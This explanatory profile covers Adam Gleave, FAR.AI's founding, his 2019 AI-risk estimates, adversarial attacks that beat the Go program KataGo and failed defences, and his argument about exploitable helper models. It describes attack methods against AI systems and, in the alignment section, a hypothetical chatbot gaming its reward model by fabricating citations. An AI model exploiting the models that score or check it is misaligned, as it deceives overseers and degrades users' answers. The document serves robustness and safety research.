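# Adam Gleave on AI risk, timelines and the robustness of superhuman systems

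## First estimates of AI risk and the founding of FAR.AI, 2019 to 2022

Adam Gleave is a computer scientist and the co-founder and chief executive of FAR.AI, a nonprofit with offices in Berkeley, California, that studies how advanced AI systems fail and how to make them safer. He received a master's degree from the University of Cambridge in 2016 and a PhD from UC Berkeley in 2022, according to his website, *Adam Gleave*. Stuart Russell, one of the best-known academics to warn about advanced AI, supervised his PhD. Gleave also worked with the safety researchers Jan Leike and Geoffrey Irving at the AI laboratory DeepMind, as a research intern according to SCAI's *Adam Gleave* (2025), a conference biography. His profile on the grant-making site Manifund, *Adam Gleave*, also lists him as a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund from February 2020 to January 2022. The fund gives money to people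 working on risks to humanity's long-run future, including AI.

Alignment and robustness are recurring terms in Gleave's work. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Robustness means how well a system performs on its worst inputs, including those chosen to make it fail, rather than on average. An image classifier with poor robustness may label nearly every unaltered photograph correctly but fail on almost all the photographs that an attacker has altered.

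### The 2019 estimates

On 27 August 2019, while still a PhD student, Gleave talked to Asya Bergal and Robert Long of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future course of AI. The transcript, *Conversation with Adam Gleave*, is from a set of interviews with people more optimistic about AI than much of the safety community. Gleave gave his numerical estimates off the cuff.

Some of the estimates concern how hard the safety problem is. Gleave put the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has argued for years that the problem is extremely difficult, at the pessimistic end. In his description, which he admitted was "a bit of a caricature", any system not built up from mathematical principles would be unsafe. Its failures would appear only once it was clever enough to do damage, and by then it would be actively deceiving the people in charge of it. Other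 estimates concern how much harm to expect with and without people working on safety.

| What Gleave estimated | His figure |
|---|---|
| Safety is as hard as MIRI argues, and there is "probably nothing we can do" | about 10% |
| Researchers solve safety by default, unless they are completely careless | 20–30% |
| Safety work might change the outcome | the remainder, 60–70% |
| Advanced AI, if anyone builds it, poses a significant risk of harm without a dedicated safety effort | 60–70% |
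| The same, if the safety community goes on growing at its 2019 pace | 30–40% |
| The same, in the best case | 10–20% |

Two of Gleave's estimates are 60–70%, but the match is a coincidence. The first is the share of possible worlds in which safety research has something to contribute. For the second, Bergal asked him to imagine a world without the effective altruism movement's push for AI safety, or any other safety movement outside ordinary AI research, and to estimate the chance that advanced AI in that world "poses a significant risk of harm".

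Gleave's estimate was of the chance of facing a significant risk of harm, which is very different from the probability of human extinction. Harm includes many outcomes less severe than extinction, and a significant risk of harm may never turn into harm. If, for illustration, a risk counts as significant at one chance in five, a 65% chance of facing such a risk implies a 13% chance of the harm itself. Gleave never said what size of risk he had in mind. His figure was also conditional on someone building advanced AI, and he said he would have a much harder time giving an unconditional one.

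The wording matters because Gleave had said earlier in the conversation that, with no safety community at all, he was "reasonably optimistic" that "things will still work out okay". If the 60–70% is a forecast of disaster, it contradicts that statement. If it is the chance of facing a serious danger that people might well get through, the two are compatible, though still in some tension. The second reading seems likelier, but the interviewers did not press him on it. Either way, it would be a mistake to compare this number with other researchers' estimates of outright catastrophe.

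Gleave tied the lower figures to the technical difficulty of the problem. If safety really requires a formally verified system, one mathematically proven to behave as specified, he did not think anyone would build it in time, and he thought it would be very hard to coordinate to stop everybody else from building unverified systems. His best case of 10–20% is therefore no lower than the 10% he gave to MIRI's world, where effort is wasted. In his median case, he thought that a small field growing at its existing pace would cut the risk roughly in half. He offered no calculation for this, and said he had "a lot of uncertainty in these numbers".

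### Why he doubted the standard arguments

Long asked Gleave how much weight he gave each of his reasons for optimism. Gleave put about 40% on scepticism about the arguments for catastrophic risk and 20% on the AI research community solving the problem in the ordinary course of its work. He put 15–20% on people paying more attention as the danger came nearer, 10% on the MIRI version being unlikely, and 5% on the problems getting easier as techniques improved.

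Gleave's main complaint was that "no one's really filled in" the step from an unaligned superintelligent AI to the death of everyone. Being smarter than any one person would not be enough, he thought, because the AI might have to outwit all of humanity working together against it, and those people would know a lot about how it worked. It would also start with no property and no legal protection. He could imagine ways around these obstacles. People might give an AI a great deal of power, or it might become so much more capable than humans that their numbers no longer mattered. Killing everyone might also turn out to be easy, perhaps with a biological weapon. But he said that if a clever and malevolent human could do it too, the human threat also deserved work.

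He also thought that many arguments for AI risk assumed future problems would have to be solved with current techniques. Nobody knew how to give a machine a proper model of human preferences, but nobody knew how to get machines to do lots of other things that humans do, either. Researchers would not have to solve the problem until they had much better AI techniques, and he guessed that systems trained on large amounts of unlabelled data might pick up human concepts along the way. This objection did not apply to one version of the worry, in which the ability to optimise improves faster than the ability to specify what to optimise for, so better techniques make the mismatch worse.

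Gleave also considered the record of past technologies, most of which turned out fine despite people's fears. He first said that he was "not that compelled by this", because AI might really be different, but when he assigned weights, he justified the 40% by saying that "the outside view is quite strong to me". So a large part of his optimism rested on a general prior against big dangers with little concrete evidence behind them. That prior is a reasonable starting point, but concrete evidence should quickly outweigh it.

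Gleave expected some warning before very capable AI systems arrived, because he saw little reason for progress to be discontinuous. AI had advanced through an accumulation of tricks and computing power rather than a single insight. He thought a sudden glut of computing power was unlikely because well-funded organisations were already spending billions on it, and anyone who trained a very capable system would probably have trained a nearly as capable one first. He leaned towards slower economic growth, but still found it plausible that the economy would double in six months before it had ever doubled in 24.

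He still said that a few more people working on the problem could make an outsized difference, especially if they got other AI researchers interested. Nobody had a good way to get information about what humans want into a machine, and he thought the field had become almost obsessed with flashy results at the expense of careful engineering. His examples were AlphaGo and AlphaStar, DeepMind's programs for playing Go and the video game *StarCraft II*, and OpenAI Five, which played *Dota 2*. These programs were extremely strong in their narrow domains but, he said, "very much lacking in robustness". He later tested that suspicion in his research on Go.

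### How far he thought AGI was, and what would change his mind

Gleave gave a 10–20% chance that small changes to 2019 techniques, plus more computing power, would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at about the human level across the board. He gave a 40–50% chance that a typical AI researcher of the day could read a PhD thesis describing AGI and understand it without too much work. This larger figure includes the first and allows for entirely new algorithms, so long as they need no deep new theory. He gave the remaining half or so of the probability to something radically different.

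Gleave saw several obstacles: AI systems handled memory poorly, struggled to transfer what they learned from one task to another, and needed enormous numbers of examples, while robots trained in simulation barely coped with the real world. Progress in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, seemed to him slower than in 2012 and 2013, and AI had already been through several earlier fashions. But OpenAI Five had surprised him by mastering *Dota 2* with a fairly simple learning algorithm and enough computing power. He also conceded that scaling up existing methods might be the sensible bet for anyone trying to build AGI, since nobody can produce a new theory at will.

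This part of the interview has dated the most. About a year and a half after founding FAR.AI, Gleave described "a very clear technical pathway" to more capable models through more data and computing power in *Exploitable by Default*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. He was talking about capability in general rather than AGI, but he no longer mentioned the slowdown.

AI Impacts also asked Gleave what evidence would change his view of the risk. He would worry more if someone demonstrated an inner optimiser, a trained system that searches for ways to reach a goal it has developed itself, which may differ from the one its training rewarded. Inner optimisers were only a theoretical possibility in 2019, and Gleave recognised that asking for a demonstration was a bit unfair, because the people who worried about them expected them only in very advanced systems. Worsening arms-race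 dynamics between the United States and China would also alarm him, and he was already sad that people talked of a race when he saw little direct competition. Better arguments would worry him too, but they would have to be proofs or experiments, since appeals to mathematical intuition did not persuade him. A major catastrophe involving AI would suggest greater technical risk but would also make people take the problem seriously, so he was not sure whether it would leave him more or less worried.

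Gleave would be somewhat less worried if AI researchers took up safety-relevant problems of their own accord, or if AGI turned out to be further away. A delay would give people more time to diagnose what was going wrong. It might also allow another approach to replace deep learning, which he considered unusually hard to analyse or prove anything about.

Much of his optimism assumed that ordinary AI researchers would come to take safety seriously by themselves. Near the end he asked whether the safety community should try to bring this about, for example by training more graduate students, or just wait. He said this question was far outside his expertise.

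### The founding of FAR.AI

In July 2022 Gleave helped to start the Fund for Alignment Research (FAR), now FAR.AI, which did some of that training. FAR.AI today lists him and Karl Berzins, its president, as co-founders in *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*. But the launch announcement, *Introducing the Fund for Alignment Research*, names the researchers Ethan Perez, Gleave, Scott Emmons and Claudia Shi as leaders and does not mention Berzins.

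The four had noticed that many academics and independent researchers wanted more collaborators but had no institution to hire them through. Meanwhile, capable people who wanted to work on AI safety had no easy way to enter the field. FAR would recruit and manage engineers and writers, then lend them to researchers with promising ideas, free of charge at first. The founders called this "a technical team as a service". If demand exceeded supply, they would choose the projects they thought most promising. *Operations Manager* (2022), a job advertisement from the same month, listed six full-time-equivalent staff and four core partners, who were the same four researchers. FAR was not yet a separate legal entity and operated under another charity, the Players Philanthropy Fund.

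On the podcast, Gleave gave a somewhat broader account of why FAR was needed. He said the leading AI companies did the major safety work but concentrated on making their current models safe, and it was unclear whether their methods would work on much more advanced systems. Universities explored far more ideas but found it hard to get "beyond a really toy prototype". He saw a need for medium-sized projects, in which a few engineers would work for a year with a modest amount of computing power to find out whether an idea was worth pursuing further. FAR could then expand the project itself, or an AI company could take it on. This account is compatible with the earlier one, but the emphasis had shifted from staffing other people's projects to running a research programme.

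FAR.AI's activities had also shifted by December 2023. It reported in *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023) that it did most of its research in-house, with about 12 full-time staff, and had produced 13 papers. It had opened a shared office in Berkeley for about 40 people working on AI safety. It had also begun to organise meetings, including an international dialogue convened by senior scientists from China and the West, and a workshop for 140 machine learning researchers in New Orleans. With this work, Gleave answered in practice the question he had left open in 2019, having decided not to wait for other researchers to change their minds. FAR.AI has since started giving grants to outside researchers and testing companies' models before release. It now describes its goal as closing "the research-adoption gap", which means getting safety techniques from papers into use.

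In a more recent job advertisement, *Head of Engineering (Research)*, FAR.AI reported more than 40 staff and over 40 papers. Only 15 of the staff were technical, and FAR.AI planned to double that number within 12 to 18 months. In July 2026 it opened an office in Singapore, its first outside the United States (*FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore*, 2026).

FAR.AI's funding has grown faster than its staff. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, recommended an early general-support grant of $625,000. It later gave $12 million for FAR.AI to pass on to other researchers, according to FAR.AI's *Grantmaking*. In 2025, FAR.AI secured commitments of over $30 million, according to its *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The main supporters were Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing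 Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund. These are commitments, so the total is not a yearly budget.

FAR.AI says this mix of funders protects its independence, and it probably does, compared with relying on a single donor. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, backs the AI Safety Fund, and FAR.AI tests OpenAI's models. FAR.AI has not published how much of the $30 million came from the fund, so outsiders can't judge whether the connection matters.

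## The attacks on KataGo and the attempts to defend it, 2022 to 2024

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

KataGo was the strongest openly available Go program when Gleave and his colleagues attacked it. Its creator, David Wu, explained how it works in an interview that the Go website Go Magic published in March 2026. A neural network takes in a board position and produces plausible next moves and an estimate of each player's chance of winning. KataGo then runs a tree search, trying out the promising moves and likely replies and using the network to evaluate the resulting positions. The network plays better with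 search than alone, so KataGo improves by playing itself with search and training the network to predict the moves the search picks. Search is usually measured in visits, the number of positions the program examines before each move, and KataGo plays better with more visits.

In 2020 Gleave and several colleagues published attacks on simulated humanoid robots that had learned to compete through self-play. They used adversarial policies, which are players trained only to beat one fixed opponent by finding its mistakes, not to play well in general. The attackers often won, which gave Gleave reason to doubt that self-play protects a program against trickery. It might seem to, because the program trains against a copy of itself, which can use any trick that works against it. But the robots were below human level, so perhaps they lost only because they weren't very good. That explanation couldn't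 apply to KataGo, which played Go at a superhuman level.

### How the attack worked

Wang, Gleave and colleagues adapted the method to Go in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). Gleave managed the project and wrote the core of the paper. The win rates rose from one version to the next, and the figures here come from the final 2023 version.

The researchers allowed the attacker to show KataGo's network any position and see its output, but not to see the network's weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has this much access. The network did not change during the attack, so KataGo could not learn from its defeats. In the games, the attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

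The attacker was a small network that started with random weights. It played against KataGo rather than itself, and trained only on its own moves because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. The researchers also had to change the tree search, which ordinarily assumes that the opponent would choose the same moves as the program itself. That assumption would have been badly wrong here, so on KataGo's turns the attacker's search drew moves from KataGo's own network. This left out the search that KataGo would do in a real game. The researchers tried simulating that too, but it multiplied the computation by the number of visits in KataGo's search.

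A random player loses almost every game to a strong opponent and learns little, so the researchers used a curriculum. KataGo's developers publish networks from throughout its training, and the attacker started against an early one. Once the attacker won often enough, it moved on to a later network. When it could beat the strongest network, the researchers gave KataGo more and more search.

They also had to show that the attacker was exploiting a flaw in KataGo rather than simply playing better Go. The evidence is that human amateurs beat the attacker, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats the best professionals.

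### The pass exploit

The first successful attacker exploited the scoring rules. It took one corner of the board and left stray stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. Human players would agree to treat those stones as captured and count the area for KataGo. But the researchers used the Tromp-Taylor rules, a standard set for computer Go, under which stray stones stay on the board and keep the empty points around them from counting as KataGo's territory. KataGo passed without capturing them. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game, and won with its one corner.

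This attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. The result was still easy to dismiss as a technicality because KataGo would have won in a game between people, although passing was a real mistake under the rules it had trained on. When KataGo searched with just eight visits, the attacker's win rate fell to 15%, or to 88% if the attacker simulated KataGo's search in full. The researchers then added a simple rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

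### The cyclic attack

The researchers kept this patch in place and trained a new attacker. Gleave later recalled that they had considered cancelling the run and let it continue only because they had some idle processors. A few days later, the attacker's win rate rose sharply.

The new strategy was the cyclic attack, which lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones that it wrongly evaluates as safe, and then captures the ring. Suppose KataGo is playing Black. White, the attacker, builds a small group inside Black's area, and Black surrounds it with stones that join up into a ring. White then surrounds the ring from the outside. Black can still save the ring by capturing the white group in the middle, which has few liberties and no way of getting more. Say this takes Black two moves, White needs five to capture the ring, and it is Black's turn. Black can safely play elsewhere three times,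 but KataGo does so a fourth time. White then needs one more move and Black still needs two, so Black loses the ring.

For most of a typical game, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

| KataGo's search | Estimated strength | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Top-100 European player | 1,048 | 100% |
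| 4,096 visits | Much stronger than the best humans | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million visits | Stronger still | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | Far beyond the best humans | 50 | 72% |

The first two rows are for KataGo with the passing patch and the last two for KataGo without it. The patch made little difference, since the attacker won 97.3% of games against unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits. The attacker used only 600 visits per move, and giving it more did not help. The 72% figure comes from just 50 games, so the true rate could be under 60% or over 80%. Search clearly makes KataGo harder to beat, but it isn't a practical defence, since 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

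Wang and colleagues estimated that training the attacker took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. A follow-up study in 2024 gave a figure of 10% because it used a higher estimate of the computing power for KataGo's training.

### Other programs, and a human attacker

The researchers also tested the attacker against two other superhuman programs without further training. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should not win any games against such programs. The attacker was also at a disadvantage because its search still assumed its opponent would play like KataGo.

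Kellin Pelrine, one of the authors, did much better by studying the attacker's games and learning to carry out the cyclic attack without a computer's help. FAR.AI calls him an amateur in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), while the paper calls him a Go expert, so he was presumably a strong amateur. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot unconnected to the researchers. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a lead that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against several more programs, including Tencent's FineArt.

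Pelrine's wins are in some ways stronger evidence than the attacker's. They show that the weakness is a general error in evaluating ring-shaped groups, which a person can describe and teach, and that exploiting it does not depend on memorising one network's responses.

Gleave wrote afterwards that about half the people who had commented on the project told him he was very unlikely to find such a flaw, while the other half said that flaws obviously existed and demonstrating one was pointless. He had expected a flaw to exist but did not know how hard it would be to find. The results led him to think that robustness improves less with scale than he had believed.

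### Three defences

Wu started to defend KataGo in mid-December 2022, after an early version of the paper came out. He started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the new networks, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits.

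In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence after another year of training, along with two others. Gleave managed this project too. The researchers wanted a program that would not make game-losing mistakes a human would avoid, and that an attacker trained with little compute could not reliably beat. All three defences worked well against the original attacker but failed against new ones.

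| Defended program | New attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 network | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| The same network, against the "gift" attack | 91% at 512 visits | 6% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 network | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining, against the ninth-round attacker | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
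| The same program, against a separately trained attacker | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Transformer network | 78% at 65,536 visits | 467% |

Wu continued his defence by adding more hand-made positions as Go players discovered new kinds of ring, until these positions made up a few tenths of a percent of the self-play games. The December 2023 network never lost to the original attacker, but it lost to a new cyclic attacker and to another that used an unrelated trick, the gift attack. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones. It then needs to take one back but can't, because Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier board position, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. Wu found that the network's outputs took no account of the repetition rule in these positions, probably because the rule so rarely matters.

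In February 2024 Wu added both new attacks to the training data. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic attacker, which used a larger, oblong ring. It beat the May 2024 network more often than the previous attacker had beaten the December network. The two attackers had trained differently, so this does not mean that KataGo had become less robust.

For the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo against the current attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. Games against the attacker made up 18% of KataGo's training games, and the rest were ordinary self-play. In most rounds KataGo soon learned to beat the latest attacker more than 95% of the time, and it could still beat the earlier ones. But the final attacker still beat the final KataGo. All nine rounds produced cyclic attacks that differed in details such as the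 size of the ring or the shape of the group inside it. A human would find them all about equally easy to stop.

This defence also made KataGo worse at ordinary Go. The original network beat the defended one in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits.

The researchers' separately trained attacker is arguably the better test, because a defender can't choose its attacker. It had never played any of the intermediate versions of KataGo. It won 81% of games at 512 visits with only 5% of the computing power, but just 4% at 4,096 visits. The original attacker was nearly as strong at 4,096 visits as at lower counts against the undefended KataGo, so the nine rounds of training did help.

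Across the nine rounds, training the attackers to find new attacks also took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to defend against known ones. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust, if researchers can find ways to generate attacks with less computing power. Wang and colleagues had also thought it plausible that much more training of this kind would make exploiting KataGo require an impractical amount of computing power. Three reasonable attempts did not produce a robust Go program, but neither paper shows that one is impossible.

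### Why Go programs misjudge rings

The third defence tested an explanation for the vulnerability. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs use convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information from nearby points on the board. Wu suspected that such a network learns a local method for judging a group. For example, it might count liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. This works on a group that branches like a tree, but on a ring the total can travel all the way round and include the same liberties again, so the group appears much safer than it is.

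A commenter on the LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* (2023) objected that this could not be the full explanation, since KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties inside it. Wu replied that this supported his view, because KataGo handles interior liberties correctly when there is no large ring and fails when there is one, so the ring must be the cause.

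Wang and colleagues found evidence consistent with this inside the network. They compared two positions that differed by a single stone, so that a ring was complete in one and broken in the other. The network's internal activity was similar for both positions up to its 25th layer, then diverged sharply in a few places in the 26th. Training on cyclic positions changed the activity in the same places. These results suggest where the mistake arises but do not establish that the network counts liberties twice.

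Wu also wrote on LessWrong that all the neural-network Go programs of the time shared "the same massive misevaluations in the same final positions". He posted as "polytope", whom Tseng and colleagues identify as KataGo's developer. He had tried test positions on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all three badly misjudged the rings. He thought the original attacker did poorly against other programs because it had memorised sequences that worked against KataGo. Another program might choose a different move among several that looked equally good, and so avoid the trap by accident. This explanation fits Pelrine's much better results against the same kind of opponent.

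To test whether convolutions caused the weakness, Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They trained it from scratch on its own games. It beat professionals in two games out of three, and FAR.AI's project page *Vision transformer* estimates that it was "just shy of superhuman" at 32,768 visits. The original attacker beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits without having trained against it. After further training, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. The results show that a Go program can have the weakness without convolutions. Because the further-trained attacker used more than four times as much computing power as the transformer, they do not establish that the program can be beaten with little computing power.

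The pseudonymous writer Gwern, who had suspected that convolutions were to blame, responded "looks like I was wrong" in a comment on *Beyond the Board* (2024), FAR.AI's summary of the study. He noted, though, that the attack on the transformer looked rather different. Wu answered that it was still a cyclic attack, and that with so many possible kinds of ring, the one a given attacker happens to find means little.

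Network design may still make some difference. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers, which cut the cyclic attacker's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91% on 24 games with ring patterns from the original study. However, the test used an old attacker, and KataGo's history shows that resistance to an old attacker may be little evidence of resistance to a new one.

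Convolutions are no longer a sufficient explanation, so Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. A program that plays only itself may settle on a method of judging groups that works in its own games, and it seldom creates the positions that would reveal the method's flaws. Wu similarly said in the Go Magic interview that rings are rare in the training games, so the network applies rules of thumb from ordinary groups, and some of those rules fail on a ring. People can make the same mistake at first but usually grasp the idea after a few examples, whereas the network seems to need examples of a huge number of combinations of ring size, liberties and neighbouring groups. That would explain why each defence has stopped the attacks it trained on but left the network vulnerable to others. Training against a varied population of opponents could test the self-play explanation more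 directly, but neither of the Go papers tried it.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

Wu said in the interview that KataGo now correctly judges the "vast majority" of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He still considered the underlying problem unsolved, because the network will always misjudge some unusual combination of a large enough ring and other features. The article appeared in March 2026, but the interview may be older, since the interviewer said he thought the research had come out "a year or two ago".

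KataGo's training site lists strong new networks from March and April 2026. KataGo's developers released transformer networks later that year, and the Go analysis service AI Sensei reported in *Transformers Are Here* that these networks misread complicated fights less often. AI Sensei did not mention cyclic attacks. The earlier transformer experiment gives little reason to expect the new design alone to stop them, though the developers have also had years to collect examples of rings.

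In 2026, the world's top player, Shin Jinseo, was given a two-stone head start against KataGo and won two of three games, as Frank Lantz describes in *Go Lives* (2026). Shin relied on a memorised opening sequence and very accurate play, not on capturing ring-shaped groups of stones. Go enthusiasts still collect positions that KataGo misreads so that its developers can train it on them.

The May 2024 network appears to be the latest that researchers have tested against a cyclic attacker trained specifically to beat it. How often such an attacker would beat the 2026 networks is unknown.

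## What Gleave argues weak robustness means for alignment, 2023 to 2026

A Go program that loses to an amateur does no harm, but Gleave expected the same kind of weakness in the AI systems that developers use to train and check other AI systems, and this worried him more. He and his colleagues set out the argument in FAR.AI's March 2023 research agenda, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*.

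### The helper-model argument

The argument begins with the gap between average and worst-case performance. KataGo outplays every human in normal games but loses to a trick that an amateur would see through, so strong average performance doesn't make a system reliable. Gleave and his colleagues had picked Go because they expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit. These programs are built to beat an opponent who is trying to beat them, and they can search ahead before they move, two advantages that most AI systems lack.

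Image classifiers still had a poor record against attacks after a decade of work on defending them. By 2023 the best classifier correctly labelled 91% of the unaltered photographs in a standard test. A leading defence could guarantee the right label for 77.8% of photographs if the attacker made only tiny changes. The figure fell to 54.6% for changes three times as large, which people still could not see. That is lower than the 62% a well-known classifier from 2012 achieved on unaltered photographs.

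Most methods for aligning AI systems rely on a helper model to score or check the main model, which is the one people will eventually use. Training the main model on the helper's scores favours whatever the helper scores highly, including bad answers that it overrates. The main model may therefore learn to exploit the helper's errors instead of doing the task. It doesn't have to be cunning or want to deceive anyone, because training repeatedly adjusts the network towards higher scores and can find these errors by itself, much as an attacker that started with random weights found KataGo's.

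Suppose a company is training a chatbot to answer medical questions. Doctors can't read millions of answers, so they compare a sample of pairs and pick the better answer in each. The company trains a reward model to predict the doctors' choices, then trains the chatbot to get high scores from the reward model. In the doctors' sample, answers that cited studies were usually more accurate, so the reward model gives extra credit for citations. The chatbot can raise its score by getting the facts right or, more easily, by making up citations, so its scores may keep rising while its answers get worse.

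Real reward models have made cruder mistakes. Some gave high scores to gibberish text, which is one reason developers also penalise a chatbot for straying too far from how it wrote before this stage of training. Human judges make mistakes too, and in one case training on human feedback produced a robot that only appeared to grasp an object.

Gleave and his colleagues rated five kinds of alignment method on the main model's ability and incentive to exploit the helper. The ratings are judgements, not measurements.

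| Alignment method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a reward model's scores | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight: AI systems help people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Amplified imitation: a model trained to imitate people tackles harder questions by consulting copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
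| Auditing tools that test or inspect a model but do not train it | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Imitation is safer because the main model copies examples and isn't rewarded for fooling a judge, but it can't get much better than the people it copies. Auditing tools are also safer, since the main model doesn't train on their results. But if a company keeps adjusting and retraining a model until it passes the audit, some of the pressure to fool the tools returns.

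In the agenda, Gleave and his colleagues acknowledge that much of this was already known. Researchers already used the term "reward hacking" for a model getting a high reward without doing what its developers wanted. Their contribution was to treat reward hacking as part of the wider robustness problem. If so, a general solution is likely to be very hard to find, since many researchers had tried to make AI systems robust and failed.

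### Fault-tolerant alignment

Gleave and his colleagues gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve robustness before transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on an enormous scale. They gave a 45% chance of a solution afterwards and a 35% chance that there would never be one. Their definition of success required only that nobody could, in practice, exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if smaller tricks still worked.

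The 45% figure is based largely on the expectation that a lot of money would be spent on the problem once much of the economy depended on AI, and that AI systems would do some of the research. Cryptography is a hopeful precedent, since codebreakers kept up with codemakers for decades before modern ciphers gave the defenders a lasting lead. But a solution found after transformative AI arrives would be too late for the helper models that developers use to align the first such systems. By the agenda's figures, there is an 80% chance that those helpers will be exploitable.

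This is why the agenda favours fault-tolerant alignment, meaning methods that still work when some of the models involved are exploitable. Similarly, computer security engineers fix the bugs they find but also restrict what each program can do, so that the bugs they miss cause less damage.

One proposal was that the main model should not be able to query a helper needed only for testing, or train on the helper's results. Developers could also use several very different helpers, so that at least one might detect a problem when the others fail. Where training does need a helper's scores, developers could use them more sparingly, for example by having a model that imitates people write several answers and using the helper to choose the best. Other researchers had found that this worked about as well as the usual training, though it requires too much computing power when the number of answers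 is large.

Gleave developed another proposal in the comments on the online version of *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. Developers would train the main model against the current reward model, ask people to rate the results, and use the ratings to correct the reward model. They would then reset the main model to its earlier state and retrain it with the corrected reward model. If this worked, the finished model would never have received a reward for the wrong behaviour. Gleave expected the method to need far more human ratings than ordinary training. He offered no experiment, but suggested that measuring the extra resources required would show how much of a burden poor robustness imposed.

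In the same discussion, he said he largely considered robustness intractable. He still thought it worth improving, but he was most excited by ways of making AI systems "not need robustness".

### Do exploitable reward models only cost more feedback?

The most detailed objection came from a commenter whom Gleave addressed as Ryan, apparently the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. The commenter accepted that reward models are exploitable but doubted that this mattered much for training on human feedback.

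Developers can keep collecting human ratings while the chatbot trains. If it starts making up citations, raters mark down the fakes in the next batch of answers, and the updated reward model stops rewarding them. The reward model will still have other flaws, but it only has to be accurate about the kinds of answers the chatbot is giving at the time. On this view, poor robustness just means that developers need more ratings. Greenblatt thought that larger models needed fewer ratings, and that companies had strong commercial reasons to reduce the number further. Even if the chatbot did exploit the reward model, he expected this to make the product less useful rather than dangerous.

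Gleave agreed up to a point, but thought this could take an enormous number of extra ratings. If raters had to see almost every trick before the reward model stopped rewarding it, the number might grow exponentially with the difficulty of the problem. The reward model would then save so little work that developers might as well train the chatbot directly on human ratings. He also saw no reason why these occasional corrections should work better than deliberate training against attacks, which had made models harder to exploit but not robust.

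He was especially concerned about training a model to do something better than any human, because the model could not learn this by imitation and would need a great deal of further training. Collecting enough human ratings would cost too much, so developers would rely on a reward model, which the main model would exploit. Greenblatt replied that imitation might be enough. To predict what people write, a model may have to be smarter than those people, and light training could then bring out that ability.

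Gleave and Greenblatt also disagreed about whether a mistaken reward does lasting damage. Gleave's main worry at this stage was that a mistaken reward might strengthen some part of the network that worked against the developers' interests. Once raters noticed the bad behaviour, further training might remove that part, or might only make it better at fooling them. Greenblatt didn't see why brief periods of exploiting a reward model should have this effect.

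When they discussed the subject again under a later post, Gleave had moved closer to Greenblatt's position. He now mostly agreed that, in ordinary training on human feedback, poor robustness means needing more ratings. At worst the chatbot would move from one exploit to another, which would make it useless but probably not very dangerous. He also said the question of lasting damage could go either way and didn't feel central to his view.

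Gleave did not concede Greenblatt's argument for work too complex for people to judge, since the argument depends on a rater reliably recognising the bad answer. Scalable oversight is meant for these cases, but it uses more helper models, which may be exploitable too. Gleave thought the best reply was that a helper might learn to answer "I don't know" when an input was too hard or designed to fool it, so that the oversight procedure could deal with those cases. This might be easier than making the helper fully robust, but nobody had a reliable way to detect such inputs either.

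The concession weakens the argument against the way companies trained chatbots in 2023. The argument still counts strongly against relying on similar methods for work beyond human judgement, but the Go results support that part least directly, because a human looking at the board can see that KataGo's ring of stones is in danger.

### Whether larger models are more robust

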